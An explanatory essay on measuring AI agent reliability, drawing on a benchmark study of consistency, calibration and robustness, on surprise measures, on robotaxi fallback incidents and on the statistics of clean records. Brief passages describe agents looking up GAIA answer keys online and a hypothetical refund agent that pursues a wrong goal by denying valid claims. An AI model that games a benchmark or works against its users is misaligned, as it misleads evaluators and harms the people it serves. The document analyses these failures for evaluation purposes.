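Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code. Most have a short factual answer, and the grader looks for an exact match. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent handles customer service for an airline by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the team used only the remaining 26.

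Each model attempted every task five times. To test robustness, the team had another language model, GPT-4o, write five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also changed the format of dates and the names of data fields, and injected faults such as timeouts into the agents' tool calls. Robustness is the accuracy after a change divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9.

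The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. The study's most recent models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

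The next table compares a small model from 2024 with two later models from OpenAI. Its last column shows the Brier-based score the agent would get if it stated its average accuracy every time.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | 1 − Brier loss | Same, for a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
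| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Outcome consistency was modest throughout, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time. They were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order of those actions. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix of actions but 0.53 for their order. Consistency also varied with the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench makes consistent behaviour easier because it allows a narrower range of actions.

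An agent can be consistent without being competent. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%) have the same outcome consistency, 0.84. On τ-bench, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the model scored 0.76 for consistency while failing about four runs in five.

**Model size.** Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The consistency formula may also explain part of the result. An agent that nearly always fails nearly always gets the same result, so it scores high on consistency. An agent with average accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)², which is 0.55 at an accuracy of 12.9% and zero at 50%. A weak model's consistency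 can therefore fall at first as its accuracy improves.

Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones, which tended to give high confidence to tasks they had failed. Claude models did especially well. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

Newer models generally had better discrimination on τ-bench, meaning that their confidence was better at ranking their successes above their failures. This was not true on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse. The most accurate agent on GAIA had a discrimination score of only 0.57, compared with 0.73 for the least accurate. The least accurate agent was very overconfident, with a calibration score of 0.38, but its confidence was still a better guide to which of its answers to trust than the most accurate agent's was.

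Progress looks smaller when a model's stated confidence is compared with a constant forecast, which gives the model's average accuracy for every task. Princeton gives GPT-5.2 a Brier-based score of 0.70 on τ-bench, which is worse than a constant forecast would have scored. Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page shows a clear improvement, to 0.84, but a constant forecast for that model would have scored almost exactly as well. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's confidence was somewhat more informative than its average accuracy. The samples are small, particularly on τ-bench, where one task is nearly 4% of the total.

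**Robustness.** Most models coped well with injected faults and format changes, but many were sensitive to rephrasing. On GAIA, scores for rephrased requests ranged from 0.66 to 1. The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. The team's software triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retried the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries would fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would see an error in only about 2% of its calls.

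**Safety.** GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of cases with an average severity of 0.6, so its score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. A high average can hide a rare but severe failure, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score.

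### Limits of the study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also used only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and another might produce different results. Their safety scores depend on a language model's judgement, and their choice of measures is partly subjective. Testing at temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in use, where a higher temperature sometimes improves accuracy. The study did not cover deliberate attacks. The team also accept that consistency is not always desirable, for example in brainstorming tools.

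While preparing the final version, the team found that agents tested on the web could reach the answers to GAIA questions, either through a file that contained the answer or through websites with copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answers may appear accurate and consistent, but its results are weak evidence of how it will handle a new question. The team blocked these routes and ran the tests again.

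Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, specified operating conditions and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues largely agree, and offer their measures as a starting point while the field works out what counts as a failure for an agent that may encounter any web page or request. One disagreement could matter in practice. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the task to a person, whereas GAIA gives an agent that declines to answer no more credit than one that invents an answer.

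Pan and colleagues also point out that evidence applies only to the tested configuration. A company that changes the model, its instructions or one of its tools has to test the affected parts again. A score for GPT-5.5 in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence about a product that uses the same model with different tools.

### Assessors: forecasts by a separate model

An agent may not be the best predictor of its own success, but Rabanser and colleagues used self-assessment because it is available to anyone who uses a commercial model. Training a separate predictor requires examples with known results, and companies often keep a model's internal calculations private.

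With such examples, a separate predictor can do better. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a simple model that uses the record of an agent's steps to estimate whether the agent succeeded. It beat strong alternatives on both calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks. A general version had the lowest calibration error on GAIA, a benchmark outside the kinds of task it was trained on. This suggests that a predictor can be useful on new tasks without retraining. However, the predictor needs a record of what the agent did, so an owner cannot use it to decide beforehand whether to assign the task.

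An *assessor* is a small model that predicts how well another model will do on a particular input, ideally before that model runs. *Predictability in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Martí-Pérez, 2025) applies the idea to software that detects traffic signs in a car's camera images. The detector stays fixed. One can train the assessor by running the detector on images in which people have marked the signs, grading its performance on each image, and teaching the assessor to predict the grade from a short list of features. Martí-Pérez uses features of the scene, indicators of the surrounding conditions and signals from the detector. The aim is to flag a risky image before the car relies on the result.

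Suppose the detector does badly on 50 images in 1,000. An assessor flags 100 images, including 40 of those 50, and the car slows down or uses another source of information for all 100. The detector does badly on only 10 of the other 900, so the error rate on images the car uses as normal falls from 5% to 1.1%. The other 60 warnings are needless. If the assessor flagged more images, it would probably catch more of the detector's errors but also slow the car more often.

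A forecast for the whole image can hide a serious error. If the detector finds four signs out of five, the image may get a good grade even though the missing one is a stop sign. Martí-Pérez plans to make forecasts for individual objects instead, and to add reports of when drivers or the software ended automated driving. An assessor can also fail for the same reason as the detector. If neither was trained on images with a certain kind of glare, the detector may miss the sign and the assessor may give no warning.

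### Surprise at a single event

Calibration and discrimination need many results. To measure surprise at a single event, such as a robot driving out on a red light, one can use its *Shannon surprise*, which comes from information theory:

S = −log₂ p

Surprise is measured in bits and depends on the probability that the predictor gave to the event. An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. A probability of one in a thousand gives a surprise of about 10 bits.

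An outcome can be improbable without teaching the observer anything. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dartboard on which a dart is equally likely to land anywhere. If the board is divided into 1,024 equal squares, every throw has a surprise of 10 bits, but someone who already knows that the squares are equally likely learns nothing from where the dart lands. One remedy is to subtract the surprise of the most probable outcome, which leaves zero for every square. However, this requires knowing the true probabilities, which is rarely possible outside a game.

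*Bayesian surprise* measures how far an event moves the predictor's beliefs. The predictor starts with a probability for each possible explanation (the prior) and updates it after the event (the posterior). The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

S = sum over explanations of posterior × log₂(posterior / prior)

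For example, suppose a delivery robot either obeys signals, and runs a red light by mistake one time in a hundred, or ignores them, and runs a red light half the time. Three people see it run a red light. The first had thought there was a 10% chance that it ignored signals, so they gave the event a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%, and now think it 85% likely that the robot ignores signals. The second was already certain that it obeys signals, and the third was already certain that it ignores them.

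| Observer's belief beforehand | Probability of entering on red | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that it ignores signals | 5.9% | 4.1 bits | 2.2 bits |
| Certain that it obeys signals | 1% | 6.6 bits | 0 |
| Certain that it ignores signals | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |

The robot did the same thing in every row. The observer who was certain that it obeys signals had the highest Shannon surprise but learned nothing, because no evidence can change a belief held with certainty. A monitoring program that used only Bayesian surprise would have the same problem if its designers had ruled out the right explanation.

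The problem also arises without complete certainty, because each new observation changes beliefs less when they already rest on a lot of data. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the discovery of the J particle, which lasted unusually long for its class. That single observation would barely change an estimate based on all the earlier particles, so its Bayesian surprise would be small. Some researchers therefore compare the current beliefs with those of an imaginary beginner who has seen only the new event. This makes the measure more sensitive, but the result then depends on the beliefs assigned to the beginner, which are also hard to choose.

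Wang and colleagues propose a measure that tracks learning over several observations. They mainly consider autonomous systems that study their surroundings, such as a laboratory robot that chooses its own experiments, but an observer could apply the same calculation to the system itself. *Mutual information* is how much knowing an input reduces uncertainty about the output. If red and green are equally common and a robot always stops on red and goes on green, knowing the signal removes all uncertainty about what it will do, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the robot does the opposite 10% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits.

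*Mutual information surprise* is the change in this estimate when new observations arrive:

MIS = estimate from all n + m observations − estimate from the first n

Suppose an observer has seen the robot obey 100 signals, half of them red, and then disobey the next ten, also half of them red. The estimate falls from 1 bit to 0.56 bits, so the surprise is −0.44 bits. A fall can mean that the process has changed or become noisier, or that the system keeps collecting similar data. A rise can come from less noise, wider exploration or the discovery of new outputs.

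Small changes are normal, so Wang and colleagues count a change as a surprise only if it falls outside a calculated range. With 100 old observations, ten new ones and a 5% allowance for false alarms, the range is about −0.39 to +0.67 bits. The calculation assumes that there are far more possible inputs and outputs than observations, so it does not strictly apply to a robot with two signals and two actions. It also needs at least two new observations, because one alone could be an error, so it can't help someone who has to react the first time a robot enters on red. In simulations that included mapping pollution, a system that used this measure to decide how to collect data made better and more stable predictions than systems that used the older measures.

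Mutual information surprise doesn't require a prior, but it still requires a model of what is normal. Someone has to decide which inputs and outputs to record and how finely to divide them (Wang and colleagues sort values into ten bins by default). The method also treats the first n observations as typical, so if the robot was already faulty when observation began, the fault becomes part of the baseline. For example, a robot that always went on red and stopped on green would have a mutual information of 1 bit, the same as one that obeyed every signal, and the measure would register no surprise as long as the robot kept doing this.

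## Whether predictable failure is safer than rare failure

Rabanser and colleagues claim that it is better for a system to fail in ways people expect than to fail "rarely but unpredictably". In an appendix, they say only that this is often true. The weaker version is easier to defend because the claim depends on conditions that only some systems meet.

Those who argue that predictable failure is safer than rare failure draw on industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Nuclear engineers model the ways a reactor can fail and estimate the probability of each. Aviation regulators sort failures by severity and aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But regulators in these industries want engineers to foresee the worst failures and also make them extremely rare, so they do not choose predictable failure over rare failure.

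Predicting a failure prevents harm only if someone can then do something else instead. The claim therefore rests on four premises:

- Someone can forecast the failures early enough to act.
- A fallback exists. This is whatever takes over when the system stops or someone holds it back, such as a safe stop, a simpler controller or a person.
- The fallback is safe in the conditions that call for it.
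- Holding the system back costs less than the failures this prevents.

### An invented example

Imagine two self-driving cars, A and B. Car A fails on 2% of trips, all in dense fog. Car B fails on 0.2% of trips, without any pattern. Every failure is an equally bad crash. Over 10,000 trips, A would crash 200 times and B 20 times.

Now suppose that warnings keep A off the road for 99% of the trips on which it would crash. Two crashes remain, a rate of 0.02%, which is a tenth of B's. If a and b are the two cars' failure rates and c is the share of A's failures that the warnings catch, A is safer when

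a(1 − c) < b, or c > 1 − b/a

Here, 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9, so A is the safer car only if the warnings catch more than 90% of its failures.

| Share of A's failures caught | A's remaining crashes in 10,000 trips | Compared with B's 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | Ten times as many |
| 46% | 108 | More than five times as many |
| 90% | 20 | The same |
| 99% | 2 | A tenth as many |

B's owner cannot get the same benefit by cancelling trips. B's failures have no pattern, so cancelling trips reduces crashes only in proportion to the number cancelled, and the owner would have to cancel 90% of trips to get down to two crashes.

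A's warnings also prevent crashes only by cancelling trips. Suppose dense fog affects 4% of 10,000 trips, and A crashes on half of those. If its warning system detects the fog 99% of the time, it cancels 396 trips and prevents 198 crashes. A then has 18 fewer crashes than B, or one fewer for every 22 cancelled trips. The cancellations are well justified if the crashes would kill people, but perhaps not if they would only dent bumpers. The benefit is also smaller if the stranded passengers drive themselves through the fog.

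### Whether forecasts are good enough

Forecasts that catch 90% of failures are hard to achieve. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al.) describes an experiment with four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, on data-reformatting tasks. A small separate model estimated the chance of success on each task. Rejecting tasks with an estimated chance below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining tasks rose from 55.2% to 69.2%.

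That is a good tradeoff for someone reformatting data, but car A would still be far more dangerous than car B if warnings caught 46% of its failures. A stricter threshold would catch more failures but also reject more tasks that would have succeeded.

A stricter threshold holds back more correct work when the forecasts are worse at separating successes from failures. On the GAIA benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a discrimination score of 0.76. As a rough illustration, suppose the agent's confidence scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures. A threshold that catches 90% of the failures would then also hold back about 61% of the tasks the agent had done correctly. The agent may still save work if a person can check the held-back tasks quickly, but most of the benefit disappears if checking a task takes as long as doing it.

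### Robotaxis on flooded roads

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has had a problem much like car A's. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be impassable, but the car only slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety agency. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from operating when and where fast roads were more likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while still working on a permanent remedy.

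Waymo now knew which condition caused the failure and had a way to keep its cars out of it. A month later, on 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck. The National Weather Service, whose alerts Waymo monitors, had not yet issued one, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that none of the company's other internal triggers had taken effect either. It was easy to predict that some car would eventually meet a flood, but to prevent this failure Waymo needed to know that a particular street was about to flood.

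The fallback was also unreliable. One passenger told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that her taxi first got stuck when it drove into a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety.

Holding the cars back meant a large loss of service. Waymo suspended its Atlanta service for a week and also stopped service in Austin, Dallas and Houston, although only one car in Atlanta had needed recovery (AJC, 2026). In November, it paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The following Monday, it paused service across the Bay Area before a forecast storm and unusually high tides. City officials had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026), and a pause may disrupt fewer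 trips when fewer people want to travel.

### When the fallback is unsafe

Cancelling a trip before it starts is usually safe, but if fog comes down halfway through, the car has to stop somewhere, and another car may hit it. Suppose all 396 of car A's warnings come during trips and 5% of the resulting stops end in a crash. The stops then cause about 20 crashes. Including the two crashes that the warnings miss, A has about 22 to B's 20. A is safer only if fewer than about 4.5% of its emergency stops end in a crash. With no fallback, the warnings only alert passengers, and A crashes ten times as often as B.

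A fallback that is safe in most situations can also be dangerous in others. The robotaxi described earlier, which pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it, was a Cruise car carrying out its fallback. Transport Topics' *Cruise Recalls Cars After Pedestrian Was Dragged* reports that Cruise had designed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions to reduce risk and disruption. The software mistook the crash for a collision from the side, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise accepted that this response could increase the risk of injury. A car with several fallbacks must understand its situation well enough to pick the right one, but it is most likely to need a fallback when it lacks that understanding.

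Staying still can be dangerous too. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks for confirmation first. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, the company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests had created a backlog and delayed some responses.

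Failures that share a cause tend to happen at the same time, and car A's average failure rate does not show this disadvantage. If a thousand A cars are on the road when fog comes down, all of them may need help within minutes. A remote support team large enough for an average day could handle B's failures, which would rarely coincide, but not A's, even though A's are predictable.

Predictable failures do have an advantage in the long run. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, if a system always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its developers can look for the cause and fix it. Car A's developers know to work on fog, while car B's have a handful of crashes with nothing obvious in common. Someone choosing a car for the next five years might therefore prefer A even if B is slightly safer today.

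### Systems that are predictably bad

Predictability alone cannot make a system safe. A system that always does the worst possible thing is as predictable as one that always does the best possible thing, because in both cases a forecaster can give the same answer every time and be right.

Zhou and colleagues respond by weighing predictability against performance. One approach is to plot systems on both scales and discard any system that another beats on one scale and at least equals on the other. The remaining systems form a Pareto frontier. For example, in a competition where AI agents performed navigation tasks, the entry Sparklemotion was more accurate than another, Juohmaru, but much less predictable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru could be preferable on such a plot.

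The frontier of performance and predictability rules out some cars but does not determine which of the rest to buy. A car that crashed on every trip would be perfectly predictable, so it would stay on the frontier unless another perfectly predictable car performed better. A buyer still has to set a minimum level of performance or decide how much performance to give up for greater predictability.

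Zhou and colleagues also suggest measuring how accuracy improves as the owner rejects the least promising tasks. The area under the resulting accuracy-rejection curve combines performance and predictability in one number. Suppose car A's owner can identify all the foggy trips in the invented example. With no trips rejected, A succeeds on 98% and B on 99.8%. A overtakes B once its owner has rejected about 3.6% of trips, and reaches 100% at 4%. B stays at 99.8% however many trips its owner rejects. A therefore has the larger area, about 0.9996 against 0.998 for B. But an ambulance service that has to answer every call should choose B, because B is more accurate when no trips are rejected. The area gives equal weight to every rejection rate, including rates that no owner would accept, so a buyer should look at the curve near the rate they can accept.

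An agent can also be predictable by every measure its developers use and still pursue the wrong goal. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent may be consistent, robust and well calibrated while its goals conflict with what its user wants. Suppose an airline's refund agent has learned to keep payments low and refuses every valid claim above $500. The airline counts a case as a success if the customer does not come back. The agent might be consistent and robust, refusing the same claims every time however customers phrase them, and well calibrated, accurately predicting which customers will give up.

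An auditor who compared the agent's decisions with the refund policy would soon see the pattern and could predict the next refusal. The airline could then correct the agent or send large claims to a person. The wrong goal is dangerous mainly because the airline forecasts whether customers will return, not whether they will get the money they are owed, and better calibration on the first question would not help it answer the second. Rabanser and colleagues add that developers could optimise an agent for reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults.

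### Opponents who can predict the machine

A forecast of a machine's behaviour can help someone who wants to get past it, as well as someone who wants it to work safely. A hypothetical robot guards two gates. Each night, it can watch only one, and a burglar picks one to enter. Goods worth $3,000 are behind the first gate and goods worth $1,000 are behind the second. The burglar gets nothing if the robot is watching the gate he picks.

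If the robot alternates between the gates in a known order, the burglar always enters by the other gate and takes $2,000 a night on average. If the robot always watches the first gate, the burglar takes $1,000 from behind the second. The robot does better by choosing at random. If it watches the first gate with probability p, the burglar can expect $3,000(1 − p) there and $1,000p at the second. When p is 0.75, the burglar can expect only $750 at either gate.

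The robot is safer because the burglar cannot predict its next move. Its owner could publish the 75% figure without helping the burglar, as long as each night's choice stayed secret. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, mentions an application that used game theory, the mathematics of such contests, to schedule coast guard patrols.

Ordinary pedestrians can exploit a machine too. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, raised the possibility that pedestrians and human drivers would dominate the road at the expense of vehicles programmed to avoid accidents. If a car always gives way, people learn that they can step in front of it, and on a busy street it may hardly move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

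Soni and Fox (2026) tested a possible solution in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. In their model, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point, and each repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. Slowing down delays whoever does it, but arriving together is much worse for both. The best strategy for each is partly random. The chance of slowing down at each step rises towards one half as they get closer, but there is always some chance that the car never slows. This small risk gives pedestrians a reason to let the car pass.

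Soni and Fox used this strategy to control a real vehicle while 27 volunteers each walked across its path 20 times. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the contested encounters. As in the model, the closer people got, the more likely they were to have given way. But in the best-fitting version of the model, a collision or near miss was no worse than a three-second delay. This is probably weak evidence about real traffic, because the vehicle could go no faster than 0.2 metres per second and a person on board could cut the power to its motors. Soni and Fox also did not compare the vehicle with one that always gave way, so the experiment does not show whether the random strategy would get traffic moving, or how many people it would injure.

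The operator on board had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said they had deliberately tested the operator and would not have been so aggressive without this safeguard. They were taking advantage of the operator's readiness to stop, the only response they could count on.

### Varying actions within fixed limits

These cases show that being able to predict each action is not always desirable. Designers can let a machine's actions vary while keeping its limits predictable. The guard robot can pick a gate at random while always staying on the site. In Soni and Fox's experiment, the vehicle chose randomly between fast and slow, but its top speed was fixed and letting go of a handle always stopped it. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that people often do not need to predict everything a system does, as long as they can predict whether the result will be good and safe.

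This reply works when knowing the limit gives an opponent little advantage. A burglar gains nothing from knowing that the robot will stay on the site. But a company's promise that its car will never touch a pedestrian lets people push in front of the car. Few people would want the company to drop this promise, and the company could hardly keep it secret.

Soni and Fox discuss how a car could keep the promise and still discourage people from pushing in. It could come uncomfortably close to people who refuse to give way, but not touch them. In their results, the volunteers seemed to place little weight on avoiding a collision. This fits the idea, but it would also fit if the volunteers simply trusted the operator to stop the vehicle.

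If predictability causes only delay, a company can reasonably accept it. A car that gives way too often arrives late, but a car that makes a credible threat not to give way must sometimes carry it out. Random behaviour is easier to justify against an opponent who is trying to cause harm, such as the burglar, because a predictable response makes that harm more likely.

### Whether more capable systems make the question redundant

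Someone might object that predictability will stop mattering once systems are capable enough. A system that always succeeds is consistent, and it is well calibrated if it always states 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and compare it with fairness, since a classifier that makes no errors cannot make more errors about one group of people than another.

They reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy. Below that, people may be able to tell which tasks one system will fail but not which tasks an equally accurate system will fail. In their tests, even the most accurate agent failed about a fifth of the GAIA tasks. They expect imperfect accuracy to persist because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as systems improve. Even a perfect score on one benchmark would not show that a system is perfectly accurate, since accuracy can fall sharply when the inputs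 change slightly.

The reply is correct, but the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy is perfect. If car B improves until it fails on only 0.02% of trips, car A's warnings must catch more than 99% of its failures for A to be safer. If B's failure rate falls to 0.002%, they must catch more than 99.9%. Few warning systems are that good, and even a small risk in the fallback would cancel the benefit. Once B's failure rate is low enough, a buyer should choose B, even though nobody can predict when it will fail. But the buyer needs to know that the rate is that low. At 0.002%, B would fail once in 50,000 trips on average, so a test of 10,000 trips would probably show no failures, but a car that failed five times as often could easily pass the same test.

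## What a record with few surprises can show

A *clean record* is a period of use in which nobody observed a surprise, or none of the kind in question, such as a test in which a car completes 10,000 trips without a failure. *Exposure* is the amount of use in that period, measured in hours, miles, queries or tasks. The value of a clean record depends on the exposure and on assumptions that people rarely state.

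### The argument from rarity

Suppose a company's AI agent has paid 1,000 invoices without a surprise, and its manager concludes that surprises will be rare in future. The argument has five premises:

- The agent has done a large number of tasks.
- Those tasks resembled the ones it will do in future.
- Someone would have noticed any surprise.
- Nobody has changed the agent since.
- The tasks are independent, so a surprise on one does not make a surprise on another more likely.

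If all five are true, future surprises will probably be rare. The agent may still be unsafe, because a rare surprise can do great harm. An agent that misfiles one invoice in a hundred, at a cost of $20 each time, loses an average of 20 cents per invoice. An agent that pays a fraudster $10 million once in 100,000 invoices loses an average of $100 per invoice, yet it has a 99% chance of paying its first 1,000 without a surprise. An agent is safe only if no surprise would be severe enough to outweigh its rarity. Its expected behaviour must also be acceptable, unlike that of the driving system whose developers expected it to roll through stop signs.

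Engineers who want to quantify the conclusion need stricter versions of these premises. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set them out for users of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. Each kind of input must occur exactly as often in future use as in past use. Someone must have detected every failure, and the chance of failure must stay constant. The software must also start each run from a known state, so that nothing carries over from the last one. An AI agent that keeps notes from one task to the next does not meet this condition unless someone resets it.

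Few real records meet these conditions exactly, and even a small departure can matter a great deal. If 1% of next year's invoices are of a kind the agent has never handled, it could get all of them wrong, however good its record on other kinds.

### Whether software fails at random

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) objects to treating software failures as random events. A program does not develop new faults with use, as metal does through corrosion and fatigue. One that cannot handle 29 February may run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail the next day. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for some software, but DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, does not allow engineers to use failure rates for software as they do for hardware.

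In a later paper that Daniels and Tudor quote, Ladkin and Littlewood accept that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur, but they reply that nobody knows when the circumstances will arise. This seems right. A die also obeys fixed physical laws, and people can still give odds on it. But the odds apply only to conditions that the record has sampled. A program that has run only between two leap days has not been tested on a leap day, however many hours it has run. Daniels and Tudor have a strong case against many uses of the statistics, mostly because the premises are so often false.

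### The rule of three

If the premises do hold, a short calculation gives the exposure that a claim requires. Let p be the chance of a surprise on each task. The chance of n tasks in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

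p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 1,000 tasks without a surprise, the 95% upper confidence bound on the surprise rate is 0.3%, or 3,000 surprises in a million tasks. A manager who wants to claim a rate of no more than one in a million needs three million tasks without a surprise.

The 95% means that an agent above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It is not the probability that this agent is below the bound. The record is weaker evidence if someone picks the agent because of it. If a company tries out 20 agents that each average slightly more than three surprises per 1,000 tasks, about one of them will complete 1,000 tasks without a surprise, and the company may well buy that one.

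The rule also extends to records that are not quite clean. The next table gives the bounds for 1,000 tasks.

| Surprises in 1,000 tasks | Observed rate per million | 95% upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 7,800 |

One surprise in a short record changes the bound less than people might expect, because the record was already too short to support a strong claim.

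### Comparing two possible rates

To calculate how probable a rate is, one has to start with some belief about it. Suppose the manager thinks that the agent has a surprise either once in a million tasks or once in a thousand, and gives each possibility even odds. At the lower rate, the chance of 1,000 clean tasks is 99.9%. At the higher rate, it is 36.8%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher rate is now

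0.368 / (0.368 + 0.999) ≈ 0.27

The record has lowered the manager's estimate from 50% to 27% that the system has the higher surprise rate, 1,000 per million tasks rather than one. The manager should still expect about 270 surprises in the next million tasks (0.27 × 1,000 + 0.73 × 1), and nearly all of that total comes from the 27% chance of the higher rate.

If the worse possibility is one surprise in 100,000 tasks, far more clean tasks are needed to count against it. The table shows the probability of this worse rate after various numbers of clean tasks, again assuming that it and a rate of one in a million were equally likely at the start.

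| Clean tasks | Worse rate is one in 1,000 | Worse rate is one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% | 49.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 48% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 0.01% |

A clean record can be very good evidence that a system's rate of surprises is not high, yet almost no evidence that the rate is very low. For example, 10,000 tasks without a surprise almost rule out a rate of one in 1,000, but they barely count against a rate of one in 100,000, because a system with that rate would complete 10,000 tasks without a surprise 90% of the time. That probability falls to 5% only after about 300,000 tasks.

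### How far ahead a clean record reaches

The manager may care less about the rate than about whether the agent will get through the coming year. Suppose the manager starts with no idea of the rate and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next m will also be clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean tasks, the agent has a 99% chance of completing the next ten without a surprise, a 91% chance of completing the next hundred, and only a 50% chance of completing another 1,000. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in 1993 that, without other evidence, software that has run for a period without failing has only an even chance of running for an equally long period without failing. For a 99% chance of 1,000 clean tasks, the manager would need to see about 99,000 clean tasks first. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that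 testing cannot confirm the extreme reliability that some critical software needs. Daniels and Tudor, who disagree with Littlewood about much else, cite them for this conclusion.

The assumption behind the formula is pessimistic, because it gives the agent only a 0.1% chance of a rate below one in a thousand before the first task. Most buyers have reason to be more optimistic about a product, but that reason has to come from something other than the record.

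### A test for a nuclear reactor

Testing can be enough to support a modest claim. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a utility company that wanted to show that its reactor's shutdown software would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A demand is a situation in which the software has to shut the reactor down and keep it safe. The target could be this modest because the reactor had other protections, including a simple backup system without software. The company had a simulator that could generate realistic demands. By the calculation above, 4,603 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence, and the plan was to run 5,000.

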